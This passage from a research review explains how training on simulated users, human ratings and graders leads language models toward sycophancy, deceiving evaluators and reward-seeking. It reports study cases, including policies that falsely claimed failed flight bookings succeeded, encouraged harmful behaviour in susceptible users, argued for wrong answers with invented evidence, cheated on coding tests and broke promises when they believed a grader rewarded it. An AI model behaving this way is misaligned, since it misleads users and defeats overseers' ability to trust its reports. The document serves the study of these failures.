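However, all nine were language models, and no people tested the agents. Gains with simulated users may not carry over to people. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 12 points higher than the original when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, which wasn't used in its training, but people didn't prefer it. The same language models graded the assistant in training and in this test, so it may have learned to give responses they rate highly. The agents trained with *MIMESIS* may well be better with real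 people too, but nobody has shown this.

A higher reward also doesn't necessarily mean that users are better off. PersuadeGym, one of the eight environments, rewards the agent for persuading the simulated user but doesn't measure whether the user was right to be persuaded. With GPT-5.6 as the user, the agent trained against GPT-5.5 scored 45, the one trained against *MIMESIS* scored 62, and coaching raised this to 69. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user, the corresponding scores were 22, 27 and 14. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user.

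Realism in a simulated user can create a bad incentive. The developers describe a real conversation in which an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas to their sentences, when it had not. The learner thanked it. Three leading off-the-shelf models, asked to continue the conversation as the learner, noticed that something was wrong and questioned it. *MIMESIS* thanked the assistant, as the real learner had.

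This reply was the better prediction of that learner. But if the reward depended on the user's satisfaction, an agent practising with such a simulator would learn that it isn't penalised for false corrections, whereas practising with the less realistic users would have taught it to check the commas. Similarly, an agent practising with users who seek validation could learn to flatter them.

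## How training on users' reactions produces sycophancy

A policy trained on people's reactions can get more reward by agreeing with them if some of them, even a minority, reward agreement. Experiments have measured how large this effect is and which users it reaches. Its reach depends largely on how much the policy can infer about the person it is talking to.

### Why agreement can pay

Suppose users make a false claim, and the policy can either agree or correct them. Some users want validation and the rest prefer to hear the truth. A policy that can't tell them apart faces an average:

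reward gap = *s* × *a* − (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the share of users who want validation, *a* is the extra reward they give for agreement, and *b* is the extra reward the others give for correction. With invented values of *s* = 25%, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1, agreement gets 0.1 more reward on average than correction, even though three quarters of users prefer correction. Because the users who want validation reward it more strongly than the others reward correction, agreement in this example gets the higher average reward whenever they make up more than 12.5% of users.

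Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. With only two possible answers, this becomes

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

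If the model agreed with 20% of false claims before training, a gap of 0.1 and a β of 10 raise that to 40%, and doubling β raises it to 65%. If the model never agreed with false claims before training, there would be no such agreement to amplify.

If the policy can tell the two groups apart, the gap is 0.7 for users who want validation and −0.1 for the others. At a β of 10, the policy ends up agreeing with over 99% of the first group's false claims and only 8% of the second group's. The same users and rewards can therefore produce either general leniency or targeting of the users who want validation, depending on whether the policy can tell the groups apart.

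Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each question on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that did not. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Optimising for the reward model by choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

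### What people actually reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence that human preferences contribute to sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers, in terms of 23 features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

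Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while choosing the best of several drafts reduced others. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

More recent work further weakens the case against human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how agreeable answers were and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, and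 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

The exceptions are worrying, though. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the margin in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters usually judge answers to their own questions, so the larger margin there fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more likely to reward agreement when they wrote the question, because they may share the mistake in it. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture directly.

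Companies can also train models on users' reactions to their products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, its predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The paper still warns against using this reward alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

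The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update changed several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

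Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model can tell which users are susceptible. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users. In each round, they trained the model towards conversations that users rated especially highly and away from those rated especially poorly, then used the new model in the next round.

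At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the policy was encouraging users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When a flight-booking tool failed, users who heard about the error tended to give poor ratings, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Each user came with a short background description, which implied either that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot (the susceptible users) or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

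A policy that treated everyone alike would have gained little from pleasing 2% of users while displeasing the other 98%. In the earlier example, it would have lost reward. This protection disappears when a model can identify susceptible users, so a model that is better at identifying them can learn harmful behaviour from fewer of them.

Mixing in standard safety data did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

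The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them susceptible. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to identify and exploit susceptible users if they exist and it has clues to who they are. It didn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

### Lowering the bar for everyone

Real users rarely say that they want validation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a policy learns when it isn't told directly what each user wants. They used RLVER, a system that trains chatbots to be empathetic by having them talk to simulated users. After a conversation, the simulator scores the user's emotional state, and that score is the reward. In RLVER's standard set of 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe a user who privately wants to hear that they did nothing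 wrong.

Zhang and colleagues changed only the share of these validation seekers, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps, with 32 simulated users in each step and four conversations per user. They ran the training three times at each share except 12%, where they ran it once.

They tested the policies on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in half of the posts and cleared the poster in the rest. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told posters they weren't in the wrong and didn't point out any fault of theirs. Two language models labelled the replies. On items where two human annotators agreed with each other, the models' labels matched theirs at least 96% of the time.

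Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation seekers, the rate was 34–36%. It rose with the share of validation seekers. For every 10 percentage points added to that share, the rate increased by 3.1 points as measured by one judge model and 4.4 points as measured by the other.

Some posts ended with a request for honesty, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", but this gave no measurable protection against sycophancy. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by an average of 11.1 points when they asked for honesty and 12.7 points when they didn't. Asking reduced the rise by an estimated 13%, with a confidence interval from −18% to 34%, so a modest benefit is possible. The request had little effect on the original model either.

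Other explanations fit the results less well. Policies trained with more validation seekers also moved further from the original model, but the effect remained among policies that had moved equally far. It also remained when a language model's rating of the whole conversation replaced the emotion score as the reward. The rating model wasn't given the user's goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation seekers from 0% to 50% increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.1 points with this reward, compared with 17.4 points with the emotion score. The rated conversations still included the users' reactions, which probably revealed some of what they wanted.

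### Discrimination and criterion

Endorsing more people who are at fault could mean that the policy has become worse at telling who is at fault, or that it makes the same distinctions but has become more lenient. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of posters not at fault whom the model endorses, and *F* the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

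criterion: c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. We can picture the model giving each post a score for how innocent the poster seems. The two groups' scores form overlapping bell curves, and d′ (d-prime) is the distance between their centres. The model endorses every poster whose score is above some threshold, and c is this threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A lower c means more endorsements for both groups.

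The original model endorsed 61% of posters not at fault and 34% of those at fault. Since z(0.61) = 0.279 and z(0.34) = −0.412,

d′ = 0.279 + 0.412 = 0.69

c = −½ × (0.279 − 0.412) = 0.07

A d′ of 0.69 is modest. Given one poster from each group, the innocence score would correctly identify the one at fault about 69% of the time. The c near zero means the model was almost neutral between leniency and strictness.

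Measured with the first judge model, raising the share of validation seekers by 50 points lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. The second row of the table applies these changes to the original model. The third row shows a hypothetical policy that endorses as many people at fault as the second, but does so because it has become worse at telling the groups apart.

| | Endorsed, not at fault | Endorsed, at fault | d′ | c |
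|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| With 50 points more validation seekers | 79% | 49% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Invented: worse discrimination | 61% | 49% | 0.30 | −0.13 |

With the second judge, c fell more, by 0.69, and the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. So the policy became more lenient with everybody but did not get worse at telling the two groups apart.

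An overall accuracy score could hide this. If refusing to endorse a poster at fault counts as correct, accuracy on an even mix of posts is 63.5% in the first row of the table and 65% in the second. The policy makes fewer mistakes about people who did nothing wrong but more about people who did, including those who most need to hear that they were at fault.

Teaching such a policy more about right and wrong would not fix the problem, which comes from the shifted threshold. In principle, developers could subtract a penalty from the reward when a policy endorses someone at fault. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the two-answer example, this penalty equals the reward gap, 0.1. But applying it requires reliably detecting agreement and identifying false claims. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties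 but don't recommend them because the results varied too much between training runs.

### When the policy knows the user's goal

In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues kept the share of validation seekers at 24.6% but told the policy each user's goal during training, in its instructions or in the user's first message. The policy mostly stopped being lenient with everyone and instead favored users who wanted validation. When the stated goal was validation, it endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not they were at fault. When the user had a different goal, it endorsed posters at fault less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 points according to the first judge.

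As in the two-group example, a policy with better information about users is safer for some of them and worse for others. People who want candour get more of it, while people who want reassurance get it almost regardless of what they did. Neither version of the training made the model's endorsement of users depend more closely on whether they were at fault.

A predictor that accurately inferred users' goals might have the same effect as stating those goals explicitly. In the hidden-goal runs, the opening message predicted the user's goal with only 63% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Better inference should push a policy from leniency towards targeting, but no one has tested cases between a vague hint and an explicit statement. In one run, the researchers labelled each type of user with an arbitrary tag instead of a description, and targeting did not appear. That run also settled into an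 unusual pattern of rewards, so it is weak evidence that the goal must be in plain words.

The main results come from one small model and one family of simulated users. In a partial repeat with Llama 3.1 8B, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose 18 to 22 points when half the users were validation seekers, but it also rose 6 points in one run with none.

### Why standard tests miss the change

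The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained endorsed posters who were at fault 6 to 25 percentage points more often, but their results on common benchmarks barely changed. On the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, the Qwen policies stayed within about 4 points of the original model. Those tests consist mostly of factual questions, and a policy can become more lenient about people's behaviour without changing its factual answers. A measure of emotional validation also didn't detect the shift, because it counts a kind reply as validating even if the reply says the poster was wrong.

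Harmful behaviour targeted at susceptible users is even harder to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the models trained by Williams and colleagues scored the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data to training improved the scores but did not make the therapy conversations much safer.

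Tests do find sycophancy in models released by other developers when they separate people at fault from people who are not and include requests for honesty. Zhang and colleagues compared six empathetic chatbots with the models they were built from. Five endorsed more of the at-fault posters who had asked for honesty than their original models did, and in one, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one did. The chatbots also differ from their originals in many ways besides the users they trained with.

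### Training for warmth

A model can become more sycophantic without any reward from users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

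The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, 11.9 when they said they were sad but stated no false belief, and 12.1 when they expressed an emotion as well as a false belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

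Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase in errors. One possible explanation is that people often soften or withhold unwelcome facts when they want to be kind, and a model that learns a warm tone from human writing may also learn this habit.

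The larger effect for sad users suggests that recognising someone's feelings doesn't by itself make a model more careful with them. These models made more errors when users showed signs of sadness. But the experiment didn't include a model trained to recognise emotions better, so it can't show whether more accurate recognition would help or hurt.

### What existing models do with information about users

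Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of personal information without any further training. They gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, each written for a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect depended on whose profile it was.

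Some adaptation to users is desirable, but Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers have no clear line between personalisation and sycophancy. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the models' behaviour as sycophantic.

Some apparent flattery may also have little to do with pleasing the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer. The models moved towards that answer about as often when told that only a private grader would see the reply. They did so even more often when the same wrong answer came from a source described as reliable. The researchers conclude that models give claims in a conversation too much weight, whoever makes them. Training on users' reactions could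 still have taught them to do this, because a model can keep a habit even when the reward that produced it is gone.

Their results also show that suppressing sycophancy can make a model less willing to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may therefore just be resistant to suggestions from anyone.

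Current models differ widely in how far they defer to users. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much a model's expressed support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent belief in it. A score of 20 means the model's support shifts about a fifth as far as the user's belief. In August 2026, scores for leading models in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, so current training methods do not inevitably produce strong deference. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model deferred more, and Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19.

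## How training on an overseer's judgment can mislead the overseer

Training a model on evaluators' judgments can teach it to produce whatever they will believe, even though evaluators usually want to know only whether its work is right. This differs from a chatbot flattering its users, which gives them something they want.

### Two ways to answer a question

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A part called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so a forecast can look fine even if the diamond would be gone. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast the picture correctly without some information about what had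 happened in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge because the predictor has it but the camera doesn't show it.

To extract this information, developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for evaluators to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the room into an answer. The human simulator predicts what an evaluator would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

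| Case | Is the diamond there? | Camera shows | Evaluator's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops a thief | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief escapes with it | No | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Later: a theft the camera misses | No | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions like those in the first two rows, and each reporter gives its answer a probability of 99%. With the usual loss, −log *p*, both average 0.010, so training doesn't favor either one. Now suppose the evaluators got 10 of the 1,000 answers wrong. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes, so its loss stays at 0.010. The direct translator answers honestly and contradicts them on those ten questions, which raises its average loss to 0.056, more than five times the simulator's.

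As in the eye-tracking experiments, this training rewards only accurate predictions, and the human simulator is good at predicting what the evaluator will think. The danger is that people will read its output as a statement about the diamond.

The danger grows when the system uses the reporter's answers to choose its actions. Suppose the human simulator answers "yes" for 25 of the plans the system considers, but the diamond is really safe in only 5 of them. A system that picks one of the 25 at random will lose the diamond 80% of the time, even though the camera will always show a diamond.

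Training a model to predict people might make a human simulator more likely, because such a reporter has to predict how evaluators reach their conclusions, and a model that already forecasts their judgments can do much of this. But Christiano and colleagues don't compare models with and without this training, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. Their argument shows that the training can't guarantee honest answers, but not how often dishonest ones would occur.

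### Proposed ways out

More cameras and more careful evaluators would catch more thefts. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but doubt that these would detect tampering by sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think it is dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

The reporter might generalise well. The predictor already has to model what is happening, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that model into words. How natural this is depends on how the predictor represents the world. An evaluator might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A short program could convert one description into the other. If the predictor's concepts were much further from ours, imitating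 an evaluator could be easier to learn than translating those concepts.

Developers could also collect labels for harder cases, for example by giving evaluators more time or better tools, which would leave fewer cases where the two reporters differ. But a simulator of the better-informed evaluator would fit the new labels just as well, and it would be wrong wherever that evaluator was fooled. Christiano and colleagues consider several kinds of richer dataset and argue that none solves the problem.

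Other proposals change the training to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The rationale is that a human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see, while honest answers also depend on hidden events. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary but don't depend on what actually happened, and this reporter can still be simpler than an honest one.

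Developers could also make the predictor forecast the video from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator leaves out hidden facts, so forecasts that depend on those facts would get worse, and training would favour fuller answers. However, this rewards the reporter for answers that are useful to the predictor, which may not mean what people take them to mean.

### Human evaluators and wrong answers

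*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder, a model of about the same size, wrote programs to solve puzzles. The puzzles had an average of 34 tests each, which a correct program should pass.

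The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. Passing these tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

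Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers. They had three minutes for each one and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from the trained models.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how it affected the evaluators' verdicts. Wen and colleagues measured the false-approval rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

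| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

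If we assume that the models' accuracy didn't change, we can also use the first two columns to work out which outputs received the extra approval. Each additional approval adds an error if the output is wrong and removes one if it is correct. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8. The evaluators had therefore become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

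The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes per answer in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently, sometimes with invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

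Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness. These models did get better at the tasks, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from a reward that wrong answers could earn by looking right, not from reinforcement learning itself.

In the question-answering task, the model may often have lacked the part of the passage that contained the answer, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 2 was designed to read at most 4,096 at a time. In those cases, it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. The programming task doesn't have this problem, but only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The study is also a single experiment on two models from 2023, so its false-approval rates are a poor guide to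 how often current assistants mislead people.

It is also unclear whether these models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. The detector may have missed what the model knew, or the model may not have known its answers were wrong. A program shaped to pass two simple tests will probably pass other simple tests too, even if the model never predicted what an evaluator would think.

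### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A later study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI tests whether training makes models act on what they believe about whoever scores them, though it doesn't repeat these human evaluations. A grader is the process, often a program, that scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it believes its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intend.

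They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare them:

gap = rate of double quotes when only the grader prefers them − rate when only users prefer them

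A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences, and a negative gap means it follows users' preferences. The documents need to mention both sets of preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotes might infer that users do too, and use them to please users. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

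They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, so later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to anything they had read.

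Another test went beyond coding style. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other they said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
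|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the honesty-rewarding grader, the later checkpoint broke its promise less than half as often as the earlier one, but its honesty depended on the belief that honesty would be rewarded. An evaluator who saw only these results would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Developers can't reliably detect this by reading a model's written reasoning, because models sometimes act on beliefs about graders without mentioning them, and models are generally becoming harder to monitor.

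In December 2026, the blogger vigji tried to replicate the o3 study in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The trend seen in o3 did not appear. Both results could be correct, since the two models were trained differently, but together they suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model side with its grader.

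### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how this happens. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = covariance(trait, growth) / average growth

where growth is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to grow more than others. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs involve reasoning about the grader, and training multiplies their probability by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The covariance is 0.08 and the average growth is 1.1, so the share rises by about 7 points, to 27%. The reward doesn't have to mention such reasoning. It only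 has to be higher, on average, for outputs that contain it. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a separate framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be task variety, since a toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, in a hypothetical run of 10,000 practice attempts split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If the attempts are split among 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can help with every kind, so it gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

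In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks need to be.

Doing what the developers intend is also useful in every kind of task, though. Variety should therefore help both reward-seeking and good intentions to displace narrow habits, with no obvious advantage to reward-seeking. Whether reward-seeking gains an advantage depends on how often the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader rewards only what the developers intended, a reward-seeker scores just as well as a model with the intended goal, so adding more such tasks won't remove reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible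 and carry different risks.

### The missing comparison

If learning to predict people makes models more likely to mislead them, a model that predicts its evaluators better should mislead them more. None of these studies varied how well a model predicts people. Wen and colleagues changed the accuracy of the reward. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and compared different stages of training, but the model got those beliefs from documents, and the grader was an automated scorer. The work on varied training looked at the range of tasks.

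Better prediction could also help evaluators. A reporter that tracked both the diamond and the evaluator's beliefs could warn them that the camera was about to mislead them, which a reporter with no model of the evaluator couldn't do. But the same knowledge would also let it give the answer they already expected. Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests that the accuracy of the reward would strongly influence which of these behaviors a model learned, but it didn't include models that differed in their ability to predict people.

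## Whether a better model of people makes AI more persuasive

Some persuasion experiments control what the persuader knows about the listener, which comes closer to varying how well a model understands people. They also give reason to ask separately how persuasive AI is and whether it persuades by modelling the listener. A pamphlet can persuade thousands of readers its author knows nothing about, so strong persuasion isn't in itself evidence of a good model of people.

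### Contests with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

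The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the control, and how much further the AI models shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

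The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points afterwards.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

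### More claims, faster

The AI models replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

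The AI does not seem to have won mainly by understanding its listeners better. The limits lowered ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points, but they lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned by nearly 12 points each. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or reflective listening did no better than those who led with facts.

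This doesn't rule out a role for knowing the listener, since a 50-word message also leaves less room for tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each extra claim persuades a little or whether making more claims raises the chance that one of them suits the listener. In the second case, making more claims would substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose only one of twelve arguments would move a particular listener. A persuader with room for three arguments, picked at random, has a 25% chance of including the right one, while a persuader with room for all twelve is certain to include it. Knowing the right argument in advance would therefore help the first persuader a lot but add little for the second.

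Many of the claims were false, and listeners rarely noticed. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. Unlike the evaluators who approved wrong answers after RLHF, the listeners had no passage or program to check the claims against.

### From the laboratory to real life

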